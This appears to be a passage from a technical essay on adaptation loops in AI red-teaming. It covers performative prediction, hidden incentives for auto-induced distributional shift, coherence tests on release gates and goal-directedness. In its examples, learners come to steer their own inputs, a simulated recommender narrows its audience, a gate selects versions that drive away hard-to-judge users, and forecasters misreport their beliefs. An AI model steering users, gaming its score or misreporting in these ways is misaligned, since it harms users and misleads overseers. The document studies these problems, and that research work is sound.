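*Performative prediction* is the study of models whose release changes the data they later receive. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) traces the field to a 2020 paper by Juan Perdomo and colleagues. In one of its examples, a navigation system recommends a side road as the fastest route after a concert, and so many drivers take it that it jams. The paper also counts attacks on a classifier as performative prediction.

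Let D(θ) be the distribution of data that follows the release of model θ, and let Risk(θ, D(θ′)) be the average loss of model θ on the data that model θ′ brought about. There are then two things a developer might look for:

- A *performatively stable* model θ_S has the lowest Risk(θ, D(θ_S)) of all models θ. It is the best model for the data it caused, so retraining on that data returns the same model.
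- A *performatively optimal* model θ_O has the lowest Risk(θ, D(θ)). It does best when each model has to face the data that it would cause itself.

The optimal model does at least as well as any stable one, but it may not be stable, so retraining it might well produce a different model.

The 2020 paper also gave a condition under which repeated retraining settles down. It uses three numbers. The loss must curve upwards at a rate of at least γ as the model's parameters change, the slope of the loss must change at a rate of at most β, and a change of one unit in the parameters must move the data by at most ε. If

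ρ = εβ / γ < 1

then retraining converges to a single stable model, and its distance from that model shrinks by at least the factor ρ in each round. Here ε limits how strongly the data react to the model, and β/γ limits how strongly the retrained model reacts to the data. If their product is below 1, any change in the model leads to a smaller change at the next retraining.

### An example with attackers who react

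Let s be the strength of a service's defence and z the intensity of the attacks. Suppose that attackers put more effort into a better-defended service, so that

z = 1 + 0.5s

harm = (s − z)² + z

The squared term is the harm from a mismatch, since a weak defence lets attacks through and an excessive one makes the model refuse honest users. The last term is the damage that attacks do even when the defence matches them. A developer who retrains on the latest attacks treats z as fixed and sets s equal to it.

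| Round | Defence s | Attacks z after release | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 | 1 | 1.5 | 1.75 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 1.75 | 1.81 |
| 3 | 1.75 | 1.875 | 1.89 |
| Limit | 2 | 2 | 2 |

Here γ and β are both 2 and ε is 0.5, so ρ is 0.5 and the distance to the stable point halves in each round. Every update looks like an improvement when the developer makes it. In round 1, for example, raising s from 1 to 1.5 would cut the harm from 1.75 to 1.5 if the attackers stayed where they were, but they move and the harm rises to 1.81. The loop ends with as much harm as there was with no defence.

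A loop that compares settings by their total harm, measured after the attackers have reacted, is in effect minimising

(s − 1 − 0.5s)² + 1 + 0.5s = 0.25s² − 0.5s + 2

which is lowest at s = 1, with a harm of 1.75. The retraining loop passes through this setting in round 1 and leaves it. An observer could use this to tell the two loops apart by starting both at s = 1. The retraining loop would move to 1.5, while the comparing loop would stay, although its defence looks too weak for the attacks in its log.

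A steering loop can settle on a stronger defence than retraining does. If a strong defence deterred attackers, with z = 1 − 0.5s, retraining would settle at 0.67 and the comparing loop at 0.78, because the added deterrence would justify some extra defence. If attackers instead reacted more strongly than in the main example, with z = 1 + 1.5s, ρ would be 1.5 and retraining would raise the defence from 0 to 1, 2.5, 4.75 and so on without limit. The best policy would then be to leave the defence at 0.

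A developer needs more information to steer attackers than to track them. Kehrenberg and colleagues point out that a developer can check whether a model is stable by looking at that model and its own data, but must explore how the data react to every other model to know whether it is optimal. *How to Learn when Data Reacts to Your Model* (2021) introduced *performative gradient descent*, which avoids some of this search by estimating how the loss changes with the parameters, including the effect of the data's reaction.

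*Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction*, by Mendler-Dünner, Perdomo and colleagues, distinguishes updating a model's parameters, which does not change the data, from deploying the model, which does. In a red-teaming pipeline, the release gate separates these steps. A candidate that fails at the gate never affects real attackers, so the developer can learn how they react only from released versions or from simulated attackers that behave the same way.

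### What later work adds about retraining

The original condition covers only mild reactions, and several later papers try to go beyond it. Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, shows that a penalty on large predictions can make retraining converge however strongly the data react in the model's direction. In the defence example, the developer would choose s to minimise (s − z)² + δs², where δ is the size of the penalty. If β_r is the strength of the reaction, the next setting is

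s_next = (1 + β_r × s) / (1 + δ)

and this converges if and only if the size of β_r is less than 1 + δ (or the loop happens to start at the fixed point). For the runaway case with a reaction of 1.5, any penalty above 0.5 is enough. Hardt calls the part of the data that does not depend on the model the *stable signal*. In the example it is the baseline attack level of 1.

Hardt also proves that two retraining steps reveal the strength of the reaction. In the example, the first three settings without a penalty are 0, 1 and 1.5, and

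β_r = (1.5 − 1) / (1 − 0) = 0.5

From this the developer can calculate the stable point, 1 / (1 − 0.5) = 2, without running more rounds. This assumes that each round supplies enough data to remove the effect of chance and that nothing else changes. Suppose the baseline rises from 1 to 1.2 between the two steps. The settings are then 0, 1 and 1.7, the estimated reaction is 0.7, and the predicted stable point is 3.3, while the true one is now 2.4. Hardt notes that such drift prevents identification unless the developer knows something about how the baseline and the reaction evolve. This seriously limits the method for a loop facing real attackers, who pick up new techniques all the time.

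A stable model may not exist. Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, recall an example in which the data equal 1 when the model's setting is at most 0.5, and 0 when it is higher. Attackers who give up on a service once its defence passes a threshold would behave like this. Retraining on the latest data then alternates between 0 and 1 forever, as the defence relaxes when attackers leave and tightens when they return. Even where stable models exist, finding one can be computationally intractable if the data react strongly to the model.

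Farina and Perdomo avoid both problems by allowing a random mixture of models. A learner's *regret* is the amount by which its total loss exceeds that of the best fixed model on the same data. If its average regret falls to zero, a model drawn at random from all those it has produced is stable in the long run, regardless of how the data change in response to the models. Retraining on all the data collected so far is one such learner when the loss is a squared error. In the threshold example, it produces the sequence 0, 1, 0.5, 0.67, 0.5, 0.6 and so on, approaching 0.5. A security team would object to serving customers a random past release, since old releases contain known holes. A stable mixture, like a stable model, is also not necessarily the one that does the least harm.

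Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, reaches a similar conclusion about forecasts. A forecaster can always predict social events accurately and efficiently, even when the forecast influences them, but the accurate predictions are often undesirable.

The speed of retraining also affects who influences whom. Zrnic, Mazumdar and colleagues (2021), in *Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?*, consider a spam filter. If the filter stays in place for months, spammers adapt to it, and a developer who anticipates this can choose the filter accordingly. If the filter retrains every few hours and spammers change their emails once a week, most of their emails will face a filter that has already retrained on the latest change, so they benefit from anticipating the retraining. Zrnic and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, the slower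 side leads and the faster side adapts to it. As an example of people leading an algorithm, they cite ride-share drivers who went offline together to trigger higher fares and then came back.

Attackers could treat the log-following loop the same way, flooding its log with attempts from family *b* until it patched *b*, and then attacking with *a*. The patch would block only 10% of the attacks from *a*. Fast retraining helps a loop track attackers, but it may also make the loop easier for them to steer. This is not always bad for the defender, because in one of the standard settings that Zrnic and colleagues study, both sides do better when the people being classified lead. Slow retraining alone is not enough for a loop to steer attackers. In the defence example, the attackers had fully reacted before every update, and retraining still went to 2.

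### The experiments on hidden incentives

The comparing loop in the example steers because somebody designed it to measure harm after the attackers react. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) asked whether steering can also appear when nobody designs it. They call a change that an algorithm causes in its own inputs *auto-induced distributional shift*. An incentive to cause such a shift is *hidden* from a learner if the learner would not learn to act on it even with unlimited capacity and training. They suspected that adding an outer loop around a learner could reveal an incentive that was hidden from the learner alone.

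The outer loop in most of their experiments was *population-based training*, which runs many learners in parallel, each in its own copy of the environment. After every T steps of ordinary learning, it scores the learners, replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth, and randomly adjusts settings such as the learning rate. The copies include the learners' parameters, so the outer loop can directly spread any behaviour that scores well.

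Krueger and colleagues built two small tests. In the first, a learner predicts two random numbers that both average zero. Its loss is the squared error, so the intended answer is zero for both. But if the learner predicts more than 0.5 for one number, the other stops being random on the next step and becomes easy to predict. This adds at least 0.25 to the expected loss now and reduces the loss later. The inner learner adjusted its two predictions by gradient descent on the current loss.

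The second test is a prisoner's dilemma that a learner plays against its own previous move. The rewards are as follows.

| Previous move | Defect now | Cooperate now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Whatever the previous move was, defecting earns half a point more now and lowers the next step's reward by a full point. The inner learner's algorithm counted only the current reward, so it should have learned to defect. Cooperation counted as failing the test because it meant the learner was giving up current reward to improve its own future conditions.

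Without an outer loop, the learners passed both tests almost every time. With population-based training, they often failed, particularly when the population was large and the interval T was short. Krueger and colleagues tried populations of 10, 100 and 1,000. A large population is more likely to include an unusual learner that happens to cooperate, and a short interval gives the outer loop more chances to copy it. The loss and reward functions were the same throughout, so the change in behaviour came only from how the outer loop selected learners.

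This also happened when T was 1 and the outer loop used rewards from a single step, so a longer time horizon in the outer loop cannot be the only cause. Krueger and colleagues explain this with five learners that all cooperate until one of them defects. The defector earns 0.5, and the outer loop copies it over another learner. On the next step, the copy earns 0.5 because its predecessor cooperated in that environment, while the original defector earns −0.5 because of its own earlier defection. One step later, under the same rewards, both defectors earn −0.5 while the cooperators earn 0, and the outer loop begins to replace the defectors. So a learner's current score partly reflects the conditions that learners like it created earlier.

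They tested the two explanations separately. When they replaced population-based training with an outer loop that maximised the total reward over T steps, cooperation appeared only if T was greater than 1, as the longer horizon would predict. To isolate the effect of past conditions, they removed the outer loop and used *Q-learning*, which estimates the average reward of each action, again counting only the current reward. In 10 of 30 runs it learned to cooperate most of the time, because its estimate for each action came mainly from the conditions that this action had created. This happened only from a specially chosen starting point, without which the learner always defected. These runs therefore show that an outer loop is not strictly necessary, but they are weak evidence of how often ordinary learners would steer.

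The proposed remedy, *context swapping*, moves each learner to a different copy of the environment at every step. A learner that sacrifices reward to improve its environment leaves the benefit to the next learner, so it gains no advantage when learners are copied. This reduced failures to near the baseline in both tests and eliminated them for Q-learning. But with 10 learners and T = 1, cooperation still reached as much as 20%.

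The remedy did not work in Krueger and colleagues' larger experiment, a simulated news service with ten types of user and ten types of article. Showing a user an article always increased that user type's interest in the topic, and users came back more often if they liked what they saw. The recommender was a small neural network that learned to predict clicks. They ran 20 trials of 20 learners each, with and without an outer loop that copied the most accurate learners every ten steps. The outer loop made the learners accurate sooner, but it also made the users' interests change faster and further and the mix of users change faster. In these simulations, the audience typically narrowed to a single type of user after a few hundred steps.

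The simulated users were built to change, so the relevant result is how much more they changed with the outer loop. Faster learning could explain some of that difference, so Krueger and colleagues also compared learners at equal accuracy. Shifts were still larger with the outer loop above 60% accuracy, but smaller below it. The results also depended on the mix of users changing faster than the users' interests did. Context swapping had little effect on the shift, which Krueger and colleagues attribute to the copies of the environment diverging until different behaviour was best in each.

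These toy experiments from 2020 show that undesigned steering is possible, but not that it is common. Evidence from larger systems addresses related questions. *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021) reports auto-induced shift in a language model that summarised passages and then summarised its own summaries, so that each round of training changed its later inputs. The researchers did not systematically measure the shift's severity, and their procedure did not select models for causing it. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) argues that common ways of training recommenders and learning from human feedback can reward a system for changing what its users want. Here the training objective itself creates the incentive, without a separate outer loop.

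### Which update rules can steer

Whether a retraining rule can steer attackers depends on the data it uses to score each candidate. If it scores all candidates on the same attacks, no candidate can gain from its effect on attackers. But if it scores each candidate on the attacks that candidate brought about, a candidate that changes the attackers in a helpful way scores better, even if no one intended to reward this.

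Retraining is of the first kind, whether it is plain or includes a penalty that the developer fixed beforehand. So are Farina and Perdomo's learners, because regret compares a learner with alternatives on the data that the learner itself produced. Their theorem therefore guarantees stability but not the least harm. Population-based training is of the second kind, and Q-learning can be too, because the rewards it averages for an action come disproportionately from situations that the action produced.

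Two rules that each only track can steer when they are combined in a loop. Suppose a developer runs the defence example in five separate markets, each with its own attackers. The developer retrains the defence in each market on the latest attacks there, using a different penalty δ for each market, and an outer rule copies the penalty from the market with the least harm. The table shows where each market settles.

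| Penalty δ | Defence s | Attacks z | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.2 | 1.43 | 1.71 | 1.80 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 1.75 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 1.33 | 1.78 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 1.2 | 1.84 |

The outer rule selects δ = 0.5, which gives the same defence that the comparing loop chose. The retraining programs treat attacks as fixed, and the outer rule only copies a number from the market with the best result. Neither contains a model of the attackers, but together they select a weaker defence because it provokes fewer attacks. Whether the retraining programs and the outer rule count as one system depends on where the system's boundary is drawn, but the steering occurs only when they are combined.

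In a red-teaming pipeline, the corresponding choice is how the release gate tests its candidates. A gate that uses stored attacks scores every candidate on the same data and cannot select for influence. If the red-teamer instead searches for new attacks on each candidate, as in Shi and colleagues' work on Gemini 2.5, the gate accounts for the red-teamer's reaction, and the resulting loop would steer real attackers well only if they react the same way. A company can select for influence on real attackers by releasing several versions to different groups of customers, waiting, and keeping the one with the fewest successful attacks. The outcome-selecting loop in the earlier example could therefore track or steer, depending on whether its trials last long enough for attackers to respond.

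This kind of selection could also go wrong as the news recommender did. Suppose the score is the share of conversations that the judge labels as failures. A version could lower that share by driving away people whose legitimate requests are hard to judge, and a gate that compared versions after some months of use would select it. If the gate instead tested candidates on a fixed set of conversations, losing those users would not improve a version's score, although refusing their requests still might.

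A training rule that cannot select for influence on attackers can still influence them heavily. In the defence example, plain retraining doubled the intensity of attacks. *stop gradients lead to fixed point predictions* raises a subtler concern about predictors whose training ignores the effect of their predictions on the outcome. Such training settles only at a prediction that comes true, so these predictors can still end up optimising outcomes to find one. Rewarding a predictor for its effect on the outcome creates a different problem. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues found in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* that a forecaster who maximises the expected score will generally misreport its beliefs if the forecast can change the outcome.

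Retraining probably steers real attackers only weakly when releases are monthly. In the example, the comparing loop's advantage is 0.25 units of harm, which may be too small to detect in a few months of noisy data while attackers are also changing for other reasons. Releasing versions to many groups at once would provide more comparisons, but it would also be closer to population-based training. To get the comparisons without selecting for influence, a developer could rotate versions among the groups, as in context swapping, so that each version faces attackers shaped by another version. The news experiment gives some reason to doubt that this would work once the groups had become very different.

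## Coherence tests on the loop's choices

Every adaptation loop leaves a record of decisions, even if nobody experiments on it. The release gate accepts some versions and rejects others, and somebody decides how much to spend on testing for each kind of attack. A coherence test treats these decisions as the loop's choices and checks whether a single set of preferences could explain them all. Drexler argued that the usual standard is so easy to meet that passing is almost no evidence of an agent. But he had single services in mind, and a loop that makes many releases has more opportunities to make inconsistent choices.

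### What coherence requires

The standard comes from von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem about preferences between *lotteries*, which are options whose outcomes have known probabilities. A chooser's preferences fit the maximisation of average utility if and only if they meet four conditions:

- *Completeness*: of any two lotteries, the chooser prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- *Transitivity*: if X is at least as good as Y, and Y is at least as good as Z, then X is at least as good as Z.
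- *Independence*: if the chooser prefers X to Y, it also prefers a gamble between X and Z to a gamble between Y and Z at the same odds.
- *Continuity*: if the chooser prefers X to Y and Y to Z, then some gamble between X and Z is better than Y, and another is worse.

The usual argument for transitivity is the *money pump*. Suppose someone prefers apples to bananas, bananas to cherries and cherries to apples, and will pay a penny for each swap. A trader can take three pennies from them and leave them with the fruit they started with. Arbital's *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, an online introduction to these arguments, notes that there are at least six consistent ways to rank three pizza toppings, and someone with any of these rankings would avoid paying to go in circles. Coherence therefore rules out circular preferences but does not determine which ranking someone should have.

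Beliefs can also lead to a sure loss. Suppose a forecaster in the loop assigns an 80% chance to the next attack coming from family *a* and a 30% chance to it coming from family *b*, although every attack comes from exactly one of them. An opponent can sell the forecaster two bets at those prices, each paying 1 if the attack comes from its family. The opponent collects 1.10 and pays out 1 whatever happens. Andrews (2026), in *Revealed Rationality*, measures this incoherence by the guaranteed profit per unit of total stake, which here is 0.05. The measure is zero if and only if the assigned chances fit some probability distribution, and an observer can calculate it without knowing which attack came.

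### A release gate that goes in a circle

Suppose a developer tests three versions of the service on three suites of attacks. The table gives the percentage of attacks that each version blocks.

| Suite | Version 1 | Version 2 | Version 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 80 | 70 |
| B | 70 | 90 | 80 |
| C | 80 | 70 | 90 |

From best to worst, suite A ranks the versions 1-2-3, suite B ranks them 2-3-1 and suite C ranks them 3-1-2. The gate ships a candidate if it beats the current version on most suites. If version 1 is in service, version 3 beats it on B and C, so the gate ships version 3. Version 2 then beats version 3 on A and B, and version 1 beats version 2 on A and C. After three releases, each an improvement by the gate's rule, the service is back to version 1 and the developer has paid for all three. This is Condorcet's voting paradox, with test suites in place of voters.

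A gate that uses a weighted average score cannot rank versions in a circle, because it gives each version a single number. With weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 on the three suites, the versions score 82, 81 and 77, so version 1 stays. With the weights reversed, they score 79, 78 and 83, so version 3 replaces it. With equal weights, all three score 80 and there is no reason to change versions. If the developer revises the weights each month to reflect which attacks are common, the gate might still ship version 3 and later return to version 1. This would not be a contradiction, because the standard changed between the releases.

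A short record is weak evidence of coherence. Three versions allow three pairwise comparisons with eight possible patterns of winners, and only two of them are circles. A gate that decided every comparison by flipping a coin would therefore pass 75% of the time. With ten versions there are 45 comparisons, and the coin-flipping gate would pass about once in ten million tries.

However, an ordinary release history contains very few of those comparisons. If ten versions ship in turn and the gate compares each only with the one before, it makes nine comparisons. These cannot form a circle unless an old version returns, so the history passes however arbitrary the gate is. To run a real test, the developer would have to keep the old versions and put the remaining pairs through the gate, which should take little effort if the gate is a program.

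### Spending on tests

The second kind of choice is how to divide a testing budget. Suppose the loop has 10 units of money each month. In the first month, a test against *a* costs 2 units and a test against *b* costs 1, and the loop buys 4 tests of *a* and 2 of *b*. In the second month the costs swap, and it buys 2 tests of *a* and 4 of *b*.

| Costs of tests | Price of (4, 2) | Price of (2, 4) | Loop buys |
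|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1) | 10 | 8 | (4, 2) |
| (1, 2) | 8 | 10 | (2, 4) |

In each month, the loop could have chosen the other month's bundle and had 2 units left over. In the first month, it could have used those for another test of *a*, giving (3, 4). If more tests are always better, (3, 4) is better than (2, 4), so choosing (4, 2) over (3, 4) implies that (4, 2) is also better than (2, 4). In the second month, the loop chose (2, 4) when it could have had (4, 3), which by the same reasoning implies that (2, 4) is better than (4, 2). No utility function that increases with the number of tests fits both choices.

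Economists call this *revealed preference*. As Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah (2024), in *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles*, explain, buying one bundle when another costs no more reveals that the first is at least as good, and if the other costs strictly less, the first is better. The *generalised axiom of revealed preference* (GARP) forbids any chain of these comparisons that returns to its starting point and includes a strict one. Afriat's theorem states that purchases satisfy GARP if and only if some increasing utility function explains them all. An equivalent condition is that there are numbers u and positive numbers λ such that, for every pair of purchases s and t,

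u_s ≤ u_t + λ_t × (price of bundle s at costs t − price of bundle t at costs t)

For the two months this gives

u_2 ≤ u_1 − 2λ_1

u_1 ≤ u_2 − 2λ_2

which cannot both be true. When the numbers do exist, the observer can build a utility function from them. According to *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (2025), checking GARP on N purchases takes a number of steps proportional to N³, so even a long record is manageable.

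The theorem assumes that the buyer can purchase fractions of a unit. Dziewulski and colleagues cite a result that a buyer restricted to whole units may violate GARP while maximising utility, because the money left over may be too little to buy another unit. Here the money left over is enough for at least one more test in either month, so the contradiction still holds.

The *critical cost efficiency index* is a common measure of how serious a violation is. It counts a bundle as rejected only if its price was at most a fraction e of what the buyer spent. The index is the largest e at which the contradiction disappears. Each rejected bundle cost 8 of the 10 units spent, so the index is 0.8. *The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT* (2023) offers one interpretation, that the buyer could have reached the same utility for less money, although Andrews cites objections to such readings.

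A high index may also reflect an easy test. A loop that divided its 10 units at random each month would pass the two-month test eight times out of nine, because it fails only if it spends more than two thirds of its budget on the more expensive option in both months. Andrews makes a similar point about the 2023 experiments, in which GPT-3.5 had an average index above 0.997. Those tasks had only two goods and relatively few budgets, and he expects richer settings to be more demanding. Synthetic choice problems are quick to generate, so a developer could run a loop's budgeting program on hundreds of different sets of costs in an afternoon.

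Andrews also recommends giving a language model one role for each batch of questions and testing consistency only within that role, since a weather forecaster and a shopper need not agree. The corresponding precaution for a loop is to hold the mix of attacks fixed. Suppose that the value of the tests is

q log x + (1 − q) log y

where x and y are the numbers of tests of *a* and *b*, q is the share of attacks from *a*, and each further test of the same family adds less. The best plan spends the fraction q of the budget on *a*. If q is 0.8 in the first month, it spends 8 units on *a* and 2 on *b*, which buys (4, 2). If q is 0.2 in the second month, it buys (2, 4). The purchases that looked contradictory are exactly what a loop would make if it maximised this one function while the attackers moved from *a* to *b*. The violation shows that no increasing function of the number of tests *alone*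 explains the purchases.

### Attackers and defenders that train against each other

Self-play can go in circles even when both players are consistent. In the worked example, a patch blocks 90% of attacks from the family it targets and 10% from the other. Suppose the attacker can now choose the family, and each side in turn makes its best reply to the other's latest move.

| Who moves | Patch aims at | Attack comes from | Attacks blocked |
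|---|---|---|---|
| (start) | *a* | *b* | 10% |
| Defender | *b* | *b* | 90% |
| Attacker | *b* | *a* | 10% |
| Defender | *a* | *a* | 90% |
| Attacker | *a* | *b* | 10% |

After four moves, both sides are back where they started. Each release raised the blocking rate on current attacks by 80 percentage points, but together the two releases restored the original patch. A developer could avoid this cycle by aiming the patch at *a* for a random half of users and at *b* for the other half, which blocks 50% of attacks whatever the attacker does. If the attacker also splits its attacks evenly between the families, neither side can gain by changing its strategy alone. The safety guarantee that Liu and colleagues proved applies only at such an equilibrium, and responding only to the latest opponent may not lead to one. Training against a varied group of opponents, as OpenAI did with GPT-Red, should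 make cycles less likely, because a defender then loses reward if it stops blocking an older attack.

The defender's moves resemble the majority gate's cycle, since it spends resources to get *b* and then spends more to get *a* again. However, it prefers *b* only when attacks come from *b*, and *a* only when they come from *a*. Its preferences are transitive once the outcome includes the attack, but they don't account for the attacker's next move.

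The pair of players, taken as one chooser, is another matter. To fit all four moves as improvements, a utility function for the pair would have to rise at every row of the table and still end at its starting value, which is impossible. Adding the two objectives does not help. If the defender's utility is the share of attacks blocked, the attacker's is the negative of that share, and w is the weight on the defender, then their sum is

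w × share − (1 − w) × share = (2w − 1) × share

When w is above one half, this rises on the defender's moves and falls on the attacker's, and the reverse happens when w is below one half. At one half it is always zero, as it was for Liu and colleagues' game. A developer who runs the game to get a robust defender can still have a single goal, but that goal lies in how the developer uses the results.

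### Any behaviour maximises something

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, disputes that coherence can reveal goals at all. Shah, in *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior*, supposes that an observer knows a system's whole policy, and defines a utility function over histories and actions:

U(h, a) = 1 if the policy would take action a after history h, and 0 otherwise

The system earns 1 at every step, which is the maximum, so it maximises U. A function like this can be constructed for any policy. The majority gate, for instance, maximises a function that awards a point for shipping version 3 after version 1, version 2 after version 3, and version 1 after version 2. If the outcome is the whole history, the service never returns to an earlier outcome, because version 1 in April is a different outcome from version 1 in January.

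McGregor and colleagues proved a related result with imagined environments, but Shah argues against a particular inference. Some researchers had reasoned that a very intelligent system would avoid exploitable mistakes, so it would look like a maximiser of expected utility and would therefore be dangerously goal-directed. Shah accepts that we should not expect to notice incoherence in such a system, but he denies that looking like a maximiser makes it dangerously goal-directed. He also explains that the theorem has little force here because most of its four conditions concern lotteries. If every action leads to a known result, the conditions require only a transitive ranking, and an observer who sees a system choose one history can always rank that history highest.

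One reply, *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, accepts that the argument is technically sound but says it overlooks that a system *worth* modelling as a utility maximiser will tend to seem goal-directed. This is another form of the description-length test. Shah's function for the majority gate just copies the gate's rule, so it doesn't shorten the description, whereas "ship the version with the highest weighted score" can summarise 45 comparisons in a line.

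Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, argues against Shah that coherence arguments still describe a pressure towards goal-directedness, which she defines as consistently doing whatever makes certain favoured outcomes more likely. In *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?*, AI Impacts grants that any history of behaviour is consistent with coherence, then asks how systems would differ if they tended to become more coherent. For a release gate, the pressure comes from a developer who already cares about the version in service and its cost. A developer who pays for three releases and gets version 1 back has a reason to replace the gate with one that cannot go in a circle. This pressure would not remove a circle that nobody noticed or paid for.

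### The objection to completeness

The philosopher Elliott Thornley, writing as EJT in *There are no coherence theorems*, disputes an earlier step in the argument, the claim that theorems show that anything other than an expected-utility maximiser is liable to pursue a *dominated* strategy. A strategy is dominated if an available alternative is better in some respect the agent cares about and worse in none. Thornley examines the theorems people cite for this claim. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem identifies which preferences a utility function can represent and does not involve dominated strategies. Betting arguments like the one about the forecaster concern sure losses, but they restrict only beliefs. The *complete class theorem* connects undominated policies with expected utility, but it assumes complete and transitive preferences.

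Completeness is the condition Thornley doubts most. A chooser may lack a preference between two options without being indifferent, which Thornley calls a *preferential gap*. His example is a choice between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album. An indifferent chooser would prefer the egg if a dollar were added to it, but a chooser with a preferential gap might well still have no preference.

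A cautious release gate could easily have such gaps. Suppose that version K blocks 90% of the attacks in one suite and 70% in another, version L blocks 70% and 90%, and the developer refuses to weigh one suite against the other. Improving K to 91% and 71% would not settle the choice. The gap becomes dangerous if a third version blocks 85% and 65%. The gate might replace K with L, since neither is better on both suites, and then replace L with the third version for the same reason. The service would then have a version that is worse than K on both suites.

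Thornley's remedy is never to choose an option that is strictly worse than one already turned down. He argues that an agent with transitive strict preferences can always follow this policy without acting against those preferences, provided it knows which trades are coming and can reason backwards from them. A release gate has no information about future candidates, but it can follow the policy with only a record of past scores, because it can always keep the current version. The policy never blocks a candidate that beats the current version on both suites. If an abandoned version beat that candidate on both, it would also beat the current version, which the policy would already have blocked.

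In the Effective Altruism Forum discussion of *There are no coherence theorems*, one commenter called the title plainly wrong and said Thornley would need a more compelling case against completeness. Others use "coherence theorem" more loosely, for any result that links avoiding some self-defeating behaviour to some form of consistency. Thornley answered that the definition doesn't matter. That seems right for the release gate, which can keep the gaps in its preferences and avoid the loss whatever the theorems are called. But those gaps are hard to see in a release history. If the gate accepts L and refuses the third candidate, its choices fit a complete ranking of L first, K second and the third candidate last. An observer would have to offer the gate slightly better and slightly worse copies of K to find out that it follows no such ranking.

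### Which outcomes give the test content

Any set of choices passes a coherence test that has no restrictions. Dziewulski and colleagues note that a constant utility function, which makes the buyer indifferent between all bundles, fits any set of purchases. Afriat's theorem excludes this function by assuming that more is better. For releases, the test restricts what counts as an outcome. The table describes the same decisions in different ways.

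| Decisions | What counts as the outcome | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Majority gate's three releases | Version in service | Fails |
| Majority gate's three releases | Version and date | Passes |
| Two months of test purchases | Number of tests | Fails |
| Two months of test purchases, with q falling from 0.8 to 0.2 | Number of tests and mix of attacks | Passes |
| Log-following loop, before and during a malfunction | Family the patch aims at | Passes |
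| Log-following loop, before and during a malfunction | Share of attacks blocked | Fails |

In the last two rows, q stays at 0.8 and p falls from 0.9 to 0.1. The loop aims at *a* both times, so its choice of target is consistent. But it first chooses 74% over 26% and then 26% over 74%, and no increasing function of the share blocked fits both choices. The outcome-selecting loop passes when its choices are described by the share blocked, because it chooses 74% each time.

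A sensible description includes what people affected by the service would care about, such as the attacks blocked and the cost, and leaves out dates and the system's own actions. It should also include the mix of attacks if that mix affects the value of a version or a test. The observer should choose the description before looking at the record, since a detailed enough description can make any failure disappear.

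Even a well-chosen description does not convict the log-following loop, which could not know that aiming at *a* had become the worse choice. Suppose that running trials costs the outcome-selecting loop the equivalent of 1 percentage point of blocked attacks. It then achieves 73% with or without a malfunction, against 74% and 26% for the log-following loop, so neither policy dominates the other. If m is the chance of a malfunction, skipping the trials is better on average when

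74 − 48m > 73

or when m is below about 2%. A designer who thought malfunctions rarer than that could coherently choose the log-following loop, which is not an agent by the causal definition. Coherence also allows the outcome-selecting loop, which is an agent by that definition, if the designer thinks malfunctions more common.

Passing the test mainly shows that the gate applies one standard. Andrews points out that a model whose choices satisfy the conditions cannot fail any further test of rationality on the same data, but that the objective behind those choices could still be terrible. A gate that always ships the version with the shortest average answers will never choose in a cycle, and it will pass all 45 comparisons among ten versions. A gate that uses a weighted average of old attack scores also passes, even after attackers have abandoned every attack in the suites. Both gates rank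 whatever the trainer submits and do nothing to obtain a better candidate, so their choices would remain coherent even if the trainer stopped improving the service.

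## Robustness to disturbance as a test

Coherence tests are based only on a loop's choices. Under an older criterion, based on outcomes, a system is directed at an end if it reaches that end from many starting points and returns to it after a disturbance. A developer can apply this criterion to an adaptation loop by damaging the service and checking whether its resistance to attack recovers.

### Persistence and plasticity

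The modern version of the idea began with *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow, 1943). Pickering, in *The Birth of Cybernetics*, traces the paper to Wiener and Bigelow's wartime attempt to build a device that predicted where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell arrived. The paper calls behaviour purposeful if an observer can interpret it as directed towards a final condition. Purposeful behaviour is *teleological* if it is controlled by negative feedback, which uses the remaining distance from the goal to correct the movement. A target-seeking torpedo meets both conditions. A clock is designed for a purpose, but its behaviour is not purposeful in this sense because its movement has no final condition. A frog's strike at a fly may be purposeful, but it involves no feedback because it is over before the frog could use sight to correct it.

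Rosenblueth and colleagues also distinguish following from predicting. An amoeba moves towards a source's current position, while a cat runs to where the mouse is going to be. A loop that retrains on last month's attacks resembles the amoeba, and a loop whose red-teamer finds attacks before outsiders do is somewhat closer to the cat. Feedback can also fail if a machine overshoots its target and then overcorrects, swinging more and more widely until it misses.

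Bedau's *Goal-directed systems and the good* explains two signs of a goal-directed system that the philosopher Ernest Nagel named. Behaviour is *plastic* if the system can reach the goal by alternative paths or from different starting positions. It is *persistent* if the system adjusts, within limits, to anything that could keep it from the goal. Nagel's example was the water content of mammalian blood, which stays near 90% because the kidneys remove water and the muscles release it.

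In *Agency as Internal Control*, Babcock and McShea (2024) use the same two terms, but define persistence as returning to a trajectory after a disturbance and plasticity as finding it from different starting points. Their definition of plasticity does not mention alternative paths. This matters for a loop because retraining the service after a bad release is easier than finding a different defence when retraining is impossible.

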